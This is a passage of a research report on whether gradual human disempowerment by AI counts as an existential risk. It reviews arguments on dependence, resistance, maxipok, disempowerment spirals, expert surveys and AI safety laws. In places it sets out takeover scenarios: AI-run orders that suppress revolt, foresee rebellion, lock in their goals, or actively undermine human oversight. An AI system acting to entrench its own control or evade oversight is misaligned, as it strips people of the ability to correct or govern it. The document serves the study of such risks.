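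The last resort is revolt, which would be much harder if AI replaced the soldiers and police who might refuse to put it down. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that AI officials that rulers can control would not build up their own power, take bribes or challenge authority out of conviction. Rulers would welcome this, and in some ways so would citizens, but bad governments sometimes end because officials have power and convictions of their own.

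People might also keep the legal right and the physical means to switch the AI systems off, but be unable to bear the consequences. Sienicki and Sienicki describe organisations that retain formal authority over a system but have no workable alternative to it. They list six things that affect the ability to intervene: whether people can observe what the system is doing, locate the source of the problem, find someone with the authority to act, and isolate the right components; how much depends on the system; and whether there is an independent fallback. Separate backups can keep a hospital running during a shutdown, but extra copies of the dangerous process may keep running after people switch off the first one.

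In a country where switching off the AI systems would kill a tenth of the population in the first winter, people might rightly believe that their descendants would be better off in charge of their own future. But those alive now would suffer all the harm, and most of the benefit would go to people not yet born. Each generation would have a reason to leave the decision to the next, and switching off the systems would do more harm as the last people with experience of working without AI retired.

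If the country spent 20 years training engineers and building fallback systems while AI kept everything running, it could then switch AI off with much less harm. Dependence is reversible as long as people can still direct enough resources to this preparation. It becomes much more dangerous when the other obstacles mean that people cannot pay for the training themselves and the state has no reason to pay for it, or prevents it.

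AI systems would also have to stay in power. If they broke down, people would make their own decisions again, though possibly in the middle of a collapse. Bostrom's doubts about permanent plateaus also apply to an AI-run order that never reached technological maturity.

An AI-run order might be much harder to dislodge once it reached technological maturity. It could have superintelligent foresight and self-sustaining colonies in space, and few dangerous technologies would be left to discover. Bostrom gives these as reasons why a good civilisation would be fairly safe after maturity, but they would protect a bad one just as well. With colonies around many stars, it would survive a disaster on any one planet, and it could foresee a rebellion as easily as a war. So a permanent loss of control is easier to explain than a permanent collapse, at least if the loss lasts until maturity.

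### Would people resist in time?

Jedlička's objection that gradual scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback also affects whether the loss would be permanent. Resistance would act as balancing feedback, as a thermostat does when it turns off the heating in a room that is too warm, and it might stop or reverse the process while people still had the power to do so.

His historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who in 1811 and 1812 broke power looms that threatened their livelihoods, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. He sees early signs of similar resistance to AI in hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and a strike by American screenwriters who demanded rules on its use. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier displaced workers did.

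Jedlička imagines societies dividing into "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost jobs or independence because of it. Conflict between them could change the course of AI before the most advanced systems exist. He calls this a "social singularity", a sudden social change caused by people's expectations about AI. The prediction of disempowerment might then frighten people into preventing it.

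Jedlička's examples make it likely that some people would resist, but they do not show that resistance would succeed. The Luddites lost, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also accepts that suppressing a revolt could strengthen the existing order and perhaps lock a society into its path permanently, and that people could lose control of AI for good.

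Kulveit and colleagues published their paper before Jedlička's, but it contains material for a reply. They describe feedback that limits harm, but argue that AI would weaken it. For example, culture and states depend on people, and societies slowly learn to protect themselves against dangers such as spam and online propaganda. With AI, new dangers might arrive faster than people could adapt. So it is not quite fair to say they overlook balancing feedback, though they say little about organised political resistance.

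"Gradual Disempowerment" considers the objection that people would notice what was happening and act together to stop it. The paper replies that companies profiting from AI would spend some of their new wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, and that states could use AI to shape what people believe, making coordination harder. Countries also face competitive pressure, so a European Union that kept people in charge might stay free but have less and less influence over the rest of the world.

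Whether the loss would be permanent therefore depends largely on when people resist. People still do most of the work, pay most of the taxes and serve in the armies, so resistance now would be powerful. Kulveit and colleagues are most persuasive about a later stage, when people have already lost these sources of power, and Jedlička about the years before that. If people become seriously alarmed early, the process may never become hard to reverse. But if life keeps improving while their influence declines, the alarm may come too late to make a difference.

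Jedlička adds that the world might follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out with little warning, as some past revolutions did. A century of calm under AI rule would not prove that people had accepted it for good. But he allows in a note that a superintelligent AI with enough data might be able to foresee such upheavals or steer society towards them, which would remove one of the main reasons to expect a surprise.

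### When no realistic means of recovery remain

Sienicki and Sienicki consider disempowerment existential only if people permanently lack any realistic means of regaining their influence. So dependence on AI, temporary delegation and a limited period without control do not count.

They separate how much influence people have now from the chance that people will avoid losing it permanently. People in the farming country occupied by an army of AI systems have almost no influence now, but they have a good chance of regaining it if the machines are likely to wear out. People in a democracy that is handing its economy, army and courts to AI may still have great influence but only a small chance of keeping it. If we looked only at present influence, we would worry more about the farming country, even though the democracy's people may be more likely to lose their influence permanently.

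People may disagree about what counts as "realistic". In Greaves's example, a dictatorship has a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown, which many people would not call a realistic way out. Sienicki and Sienicki do not set a threshold. If someone claims that people can still recover, it seems reasonable to ask who could act, what they could use, and whether they could survive the attempt. If switching off the AI systems would kill millions of people, having the right to do it is a poor answer, unless people could first prepare a safer way.

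Sienicki and Sienicki also show how the two kinds of loss enter an estimate of the total risk. Let *C* be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings about, and let *E* be any permanent outcome of the kinds they count as existential: extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. *Q* is the chance of avoiding all of these if *C* happens. Then

*P*(*E*) = *P*(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + *P*(*E* without *C*)

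Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent, and that a catastrophe would have a 5 per cent chance of leading to a permanent outcome. This adds 0.5 per cent to the total risk. If there is also a 2 per cent chance of permanent disempowerment without any catastrophe, the total is 2.5 per cent, and four-fifths of it comes from futures with no visible collapse.

*Q* covers control as well as survival. If survivors rebuild their cities with the help of AI systems they can never overrule, they have recovered from the collapse but are permanently disempowered.

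A high chance of recovery can also be a misleading measure of safety. Suppose that 20 out of 100 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and that humanity recovers in 18 of them. New safeguards then prevent 16 of the catastrophes, mostly the milder ones, and humanity recovers in three of the remaining four. The chance of recovery after a catastrophe has fallen from 90 to 75 per cent, but the number of futures with a permanent loss has dropped from two to one.

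## What follows from counting it or not counting it?

Many people who work on the long-term future put existential risks ahead of everything else, so they may give little time or money to a slow loss of control if it doesn't count as existential. Surveys and safety laws use their own definitions, which affect what researchers measure and what companies must guard against.

### Maxipok and the boundary

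Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", which he defines as any future that avoids existential catastrophe. He intends the rule for decisions made out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole. On his conservative estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save 10<sup>8</sup> lives on average, a hundred times as many as an action certain to save a million.

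The rule treats all OK outcomes alike. A future that only just avoids being an existential catastrophe counts as much as the best possible one, so where the boundary lies matters a great deal.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that humanity's future is worth 100 if people stay in control, 60 if they live well but permanently lose control, and 0 if they die out. A foundation can pay for vaccines that reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, or for institutions that reduce the chance of losing control by 20 percentage points. The vaccines add at most 0.1 to the expected value of the future, while the institutions add 8, which is 20 per cent of the 40 that would be lost with control.

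If an existential catastrophe must remove more than half of the value, the comfortable society counts as an OK outcome. Under maxipok, we should then choose the vaccines, even though the institutions do at least eighty times as much good. If we lower the threshold to a third, the same society counts as an existential catastrophe, and under maxipok we should choose the institutions.

### Do futures divide into two groups?

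Following Maxipok would rarely be a mistake if almost every future were either excellent or nearly worthless, since few would lie near the boundary. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi call the assumption that futures divide this way Dichotomy, and argue against it in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They quote Bostrom as saying that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", and less useful if they vary continuously.

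Their main example is a choice about world government. In it, advanced biological weapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone, and a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. But it would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce moral and cultural diversity, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times. Under Maxipok, the world government is the right choice, even though it makes the future worse on average.

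MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of an action into two parts:

Change in expected value = (*P*<sub>x</sub> − *P*<sub>b</sub>)*K*<sub>b</sub> + *P*<sub>x</sub>(*K*<sub>x</sub> − *K*<sub>b</sub>)

*P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript *x* stands for the action, and *b* for a baseline in which we waste our time or money. The first part is what we gain by making a catastrophe less likely, and the second is what we gain by improving the futures without one. If avoiding catastrophe gives us a future worth 100 without the world government and 95 with it, the first part is (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The world government lowers the expected value by 4, but under maxipok only the gain of 1 counts.

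We could face a similar choice about AI. A system that took permanent control of every laboratory and army might prevent engineered plagues and nuclear wars. If losing control made the future somewhat but not drastically worse, following maxipok would mean handing over control even when the loss outweighed the added safety.

MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments for Dichotomy, including Bostrom's suggestion that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course. They reply to this suggestion that an immortal dictator might learn what was valuable and not care, or might deliberately avoid finding out. The same could be true of AI systems in charge of a society.

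Another argument is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be, and many futures would come close to it. For example, a hundred billion happy, free people on a healthy planet with little suffering might already have much of the value of the best possible future. A comfortable society run by AI could fit this description. But bad futures could still vary enormously, because there is probably no limit to how bad a future can be. Ten times as many people in agony seems much worse.

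The third argument is that the best uses of resources may be over a thousand times better than most others. A comfortable AI-run society would then be nearly worthless by comparison, unless its AI systems happened to choose one of the best uses. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about this claim. Some people report experiences so good that they would trade years of life for them, but in informal polls people generally say they would not accept a 50 per cent risk of death for the chance of an indefinitely long life of the best experiences.

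The second and third arguments put the same comfortable society in opposite groups. Even someone sure that futures divide into two groups would have to decide which group this society belongs to.

MacAskill and Assadi also argue that different groups may divide the future's resources and use them for different purposes. If people controlled 30 per cent of the resources and AI systems with worse aims controlled the rest, the future could have an intermediate value, and a slightly larger share for people would make it slightly better. This is a serious problem for Dichotomy in this case, because relative disempowerment is a matter of shares.

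One objection is that, even if futures vary continuously, reducing existential risk might be the only way to make a lasting difference. MacAskill and Assadi reply that other changes could last too, and they consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, using stored copies of themselves to check that their goals had not changed. MacAskill and Assadi list a handover of control from humanity to AI, voluntary or not, among the events that could lock in the future.

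They propose that people who care about the long term should work on "grand challenges", where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. In the foundation's example, the institutions raise that value by 8 points out of a possible 100, so preserving human control would easily qualify without anyone first deciding whether losing it would be an existential catastrophe.

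### A rule of thumb

Bostrom calls maxipok "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion" and accepts that there are other moral ends. One reader defended it on these grounds in a comment on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the paper. The reader pointed out that a rule of thumb cannot be true or false. We should ask how often it leads to good decisions, compared with other rules people might realistically follow. A few counterexamples do not show that a different rule would work better.

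The same commenter defended a weaker form of Dichotomy. Perhaps most lasting changes that take us away from the best futures leave us with less than a tenth of the value we could otherwise have had. Those changes would then be existential catastrophes, and maxipok would usually be good guidance even if some futures had intermediate value.

Another commenter argued that maxipok is easier to coordinate around. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values or decision-making procedures to lock in. This is a good practical reason for a simple rule about extinction, but a weaker reason to apply that rule to AI dependence, because countries could disagree about whether a prosperous society run by AI is a disaster.

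The reply refutes the claim that maxipok is useless, but a rule of thumb is least reliable in borderline cases, and relative disempowerment may be one. People who want to keep the rule could use it for extinction and permanent misery, and separately estimate the value of futures in which people are disempowered but comfortable.

Forethought's *Better Futures* uses two quantities that make this possible. "Surviving" is the probability that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a future worth nothing, a 30 per cent chance of an AI-run society worth 20, and a 60 per cent chance of a future worth 100. The AI-run society has lost most of its value but not nearly all, so it counts as surviving. Surviving is then 90 per cent and Flourishing is about 73, and multiplying them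 gives an expected value of 66. Someone who looked only at survival would see a 90 per cent chance of success and miss the 24 points of expected value lost through the AI-run society.

### Lost capacity as a risk factor

A loss of capacity can deserve priority even if it is not itself an existential catastrophe. Ord calls something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely a "risk factor", and the forum's reference entry *Existential risk factor* uses "security factor" for something that makes one less likely. War between great powers is a common example of a risk factor. It might not destroy humanity's potential directly, but it could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons, or to a reckless race to build AI.

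Dependence on AI could work in the same way. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is 5 per cent if people keep the skills to run essential services by hand, and 8 per cent if they lose them. A 40 per cent chance of losing them then adds 1.2 percentage points to the total risk (0.4 × 3). Under maxipok, preventing the loss would be worth as much as removing a direct threat with a 1.2 per cent chance of destroying humanity's potential. A foundation that followed maxipok could therefore pay for engineers to practise without AI, even if it did not consider their loss of skill an existential catastrophe.

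The term "risk factor" fits an enfeebled society that still controls its AI systems, but it fits relative disempowerment less well. If AI systems kept people safe and comfortable for as long as the Earth remained habitable, losing control might not lead to any later disaster. Losing control could even be a security factor if the systems prevented wars that people would have started. Anyone who thinks such a society has lost most of what matters has to defend that view directly, without appealing to a later catastrophe.

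### When a threat weakens the response

A risk factor need not grow by itself, but some threats do, because they weaken people's ability to deal with them. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt (2025) call this a disempowerment spiral in *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*. Their first example is a city falling under the control of organised crime. The criminals intimidate witnesses and corrupt the police, which makes the next crime harder to punish and gives them more power to weaken the city's defences. HIV similarly attacks the immune system that would otherwise fight it.

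They divide the ability to respond into three parts, which AI could weaken in different ways:

| Ability | What it allows people to do | How AI might weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Notice a problem and work out what would help | People rely on AI for information about AI's effects |
| Implementation | Carry out the solution | Nobody can do the work without AI |
| Coordination | Act together | People no longer trust one another's evidence or motives |

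The examples in the last column are this report's own, and they show why the spiral is useful for thinking about AI dependence. A country whose engineers had lost their skills might still notice the problem and train new engineers. If its officials also relied on AI to tell them whether training was necessary, they might not notice until much later.

Douglas and Cotton-Barratt use the spiral to answer the common question of why people wouldn't stop a gradual disaster once it got bad enough. By then, they may no longer be able to. The point of no return usually comes well before people are at their weakest. Someone in a cult may still have money and friends when they become too isolated to leave, and a country at war may lose the factories it needs for weapons long before it surrenders.

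The damage also tends to be broad. People with HIV often die from infections that a healthy immune system would have controlled. Similarly, a society that lost its ability to govern itself might fall to a pandemic or an economic crisis that had nothing to do with AI. If we counted each threat separately, we could miss how much more dangerous all of them had become.

The authors think most existential risk would involve such a spiral, but admit they do not have "a tight argument" for this. They reason that people currently have considerable power over their environment and would not want a catastrophe, so they would probably lose some of that power before one happened. In a footnote, they consider the objection that humanity may never have had enough power to see large threats coming or to coordinate against them. This would weaken the claim that people lose control, since they would have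 had little to lose.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a version of the spiral inside governments. AI systems direct attention to whatever provokes the strongest reaction, so each visible crisis takes money and experts away from long-term work. Economists who could have forecast the next crash are kept busy with the last one and eventually leave. Once too few such experts remain, rebuilding their departments would mean taking resources from urgent problems, and no institution has a reason to do that. In Sahoo's simulation, the loss of human capacity becomes irreversible in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people can contest AI decisions and governments reserve some attention for important problems. These figures follow from the model's assumptions, so they are not forecasts.

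If a spiral is the main danger, we can act without first agreeing about the end state. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt recommend noticing problems early, containing them while that is still easy, and strengthening people's general ability to respond. Someone who fears extinction and someone who fears comfortable powerlessness could both support this. They would disagree later if AI systems became so reliable that keeping people capable took a lot of effort and no longer made anyone safer.

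### Critics who want different concepts

Other critics think the problem is the concept of existential risk itself. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the field grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three beliefs: that people should explore ways of living beyond the present human condition, that we should maximise the total well-being of everyone who will ever live, and that effects on the distant future should often decide what we do now. They think few people hold all three, but say that better surveys are needed to find out.

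These beliefs affect which outcomes count as disasters. Under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of peaceful, equal and sustainable life without major technological progress is an existential catastrophe, and so is extinction in a nuclear war next year. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to reject this classification. A society that deliberately limited AI to preserve human skills could also count as an existential catastrophe if it permanently gave up technological maturity, so the definition might include both dependence on AI and a way of avoiding it.

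Ord's definition leaves "potential" more open. He hopes humanity will first reduce existential risk to a low level and then spend a long time reflecting on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that we cannot tell which risks threaten our potential until we have some idea of what it is. We can probably agree that extinction is bad, but not on whether people must govern themselves to have a good future. Waiting for the long reflection to settle that question would be especially awkward, because people might have lost the ability to act on their conclusions by the time they reached them.

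Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the subject into four areas: how bad human extinction would be (extinction ethics), which forms of society are good (existential ethics), what causes global disasters (the study of catastrophic risks), and what could make humanity die out (the study of extinction risks). Researchers can make progress on the last two without settling the first two.

This division lets engineers investigate whether hospitals would survive an AI failure without deciding how much human self-government is worth. Whether a comfortable society without control has lost its potential is a question for existential ethics, and Cremer and Kemp want a wide range of people to help answer it. They also want researchers to state openly any moral assumptions they cannot avoid.

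They also reject the question "Is this an existential risk?" as naive. They would instead ask how much a process increases the overall likelihood of extinction, given the world's existing weaknesses. They doubt that anyone understands society well enough to separate direct risks from risk factors, as Ord does. Using their question, we would give proper weight to enfeeblement if it made other disasters deadlier, but no weight to permanent powerlessness in a society that was very unlikely to die out. Anyone worried about that powerlessness would still need the ethical half of their scheme.

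In *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods make a different complaint, about what Bostrom's definition ranks as less important. The definition excludes genocides, the world wars, slavery and past pandemics, because humanity as a whole survived and could recover. In 2002 Bostrom called even the worst of these "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", though he also called them tragic for the people affected.

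Schuster and Woods argue that genocide threatens the human condition everywhere, because its perpetrators want to permanently remove some ways of being human. They draw on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who held that totalitarian regimes tried to change human nature and that people could lose all access to political life. They also quote the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured the ecological collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration that others fear from climate change.

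Schuster and Woods are less fair when they claim that only an event with no survivors could meet Bostrom's standard, since they themselves mention that his definition includes irreversible changes that people survive. Bostrom could also reply that he is comparing how much of the future each disaster destroys, which does not imply that the victims of smaller disasters matter less. Those victims may still get less help if researchers and donors follow his ranking.

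Their objection also affects where we look for evidence. Bostrom complained that academics had published far more about dung beetles than about human extinction. Schuster and Woods searched the same database in March 2020 and found 100 papers on "human extinction", 2,103 on "dung beetles" and 7,166 on "genocide". Research on how peoples lost their land, institutions and languages, and how some regained them, rarely mentions existential risk, but it may be some of the best evidence about what happens to people who no longer control the society they live in, even though their rulers were human.

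### What the expert surveys ask

The best-known surveys of AI researchers do not separate extinction from disempowerment. The research group AI Impacts asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Its 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered at least in part, randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of the question.

| What the researchers had to estimate | Median answer |
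|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause this outcome | 5% |
| The chance that human inability to control advanced AI systems causes it | 10% |
| The chance that future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% |

The second question should not get a higher answer than the first, because any outcome caused by people's inability to control AI is also caused by AI advances. Researchers were assigned to the questions at random, so the two groups are unlikely to have held very different views. Many researchers probably had no settled probability in mind, and mentioning a loss of control made the danger easier to imagine.

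The combined wording also hides which outcome each researcher fears. A researcher who puts extinction at 5 per cent and disempowerment without extinction at zero gives the same answer as one who puts them at 1 and 4 per cent. The first might want to prevent engineered plagues, while the second might worry more about how AI changes the economy. A median of 5 per cent therefore covers both outcomes, although people often report it as the risk of extinction alone. Cremer and Kemp describe a similar mistake with Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe, which journalists have repeatedly presented as the chance of human extinction.

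It is also unclear whether the survey's wording covers a comfortable society in which humans have no control. The word "similarly" suggests that the disempowerment must be about as severe as extinction. Some researchers would include any permanent loss of human control, while others would include only something like slavery or permanent misery. The survey results don't show how many took each view.

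The survey question also differs from Bostrom's definition because it refers to "the human species." If conscious AI systems with excellent lives replaced people, this would count as human extinction under the survey question, but it might not be an existential catastrophe under his definition.

The answers still show that many AI researchers take a permanent disaster seriously. To show whether they expect a slow loss of control, a survey would need separate questions about extinction, disempowerment with deprivation, and disempowerment in comfort. Respondents could then rate how bad each outcome would be, since two researchers might expect the same future but disagree about whether it was a catastrophe.

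### Where laws and official reports draw the line

Lawmakers need definitions that companies can follow and courts can apply, so they usually count deaths, injuries and damage instead of lost potential. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, is broader.

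| Rule | Main harm it covers | Could it register a slow loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | No |
| RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025 | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | Very unlikely |
| EU code of practice | Four named systemic risks, including loss of control, and others that a company identifies | Possibly |

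SB 53 excludes a slow loss of control because the harm must come from a single incident, and losing influence is neither an injury nor damage to property. The AI model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. But in gradual disempowerment, the systems may do exactly what their owners want.

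The same list might exclude a collapse after an AI failure. If the AI systems that ran a power grid broke down and thousands of people died, the death toll would far exceed the threshold. But a system that stops working has not helped make a weapon, committed a crime or escaped control. SB 53 addresses dangerous things that AI models might do, while the danger of dependence is mainly that people could no longer manage without them.

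The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did not require the harm to come from a single incident, so in principle separate harms might have added up to 100 deaths. But they still had to involve weapons of mass destruction or an AI model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Replacing workers or advising ministers is not a crime. Amendments before the law was finalised in 2026 brought it closer to California's.

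*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* lists the four risks in the EU code as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI model. This could happen slowly and without anyone dying. But the description concerns control of a particular model, and a society that could switch off every model it used could still be unable to manage without them, or find that its elections no longer changed anything.

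Companies that follow the code must also look for other systemic risks, and the code's examples include risks to democratic processes and risks from concentrated power. The features that help identify a systemic risk include high speed, cascading effects and harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse. A slow loss of control would lack speed but could have the other two features. A company could therefore report such a risk under the code, but it may have little reason to investigate harm that it causes only together with all its competitors.

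Companies' own safety tests have the same limitation. According to the same paper, they typically assess whether a model could help make weapons, carry out cyberattacks or cause a sudden loss of control. The paper treats gradual loss of control as a separate risk that the usual tests don't cover. Testing one model before release could not easily reveal this risk, because the harm depends on how many institutions adopt AI and whether people can still reverse their decisions.

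The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts with the backing of many governments, gives no legal threshold. It describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A separate section on human autonomy, which is mostly about individuals, considers how reliance on AI can weaken people's critical thinking and make them too willing to accept what a system recommends. Neither section fully covers gradual disempowerment, because a whole society can lose influence while every AI system obeys its owner and most people still think clearly.

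The 2025 edition came closer to describing this. It distinguished active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people stop meaningfully overseeing the systems because they trust them too much or because the systems' decisions are too fast or complex. Passive loss of control could build up over many years without an incident that a safety law would cover.

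SB 53 and the RAISE Act may reasonably leave out gradual disempowerment, because they impose duties on individual developers and no single developer causes a society to stop governing itself. A government that wanted to detect a gradual loss of self-government would have to measure things no single company could report, such as how many essential services could run without AI, how many people still train to run them, and how often officials reject an AI system's advice. It could measure these without first deciding whether the loss would be existential.
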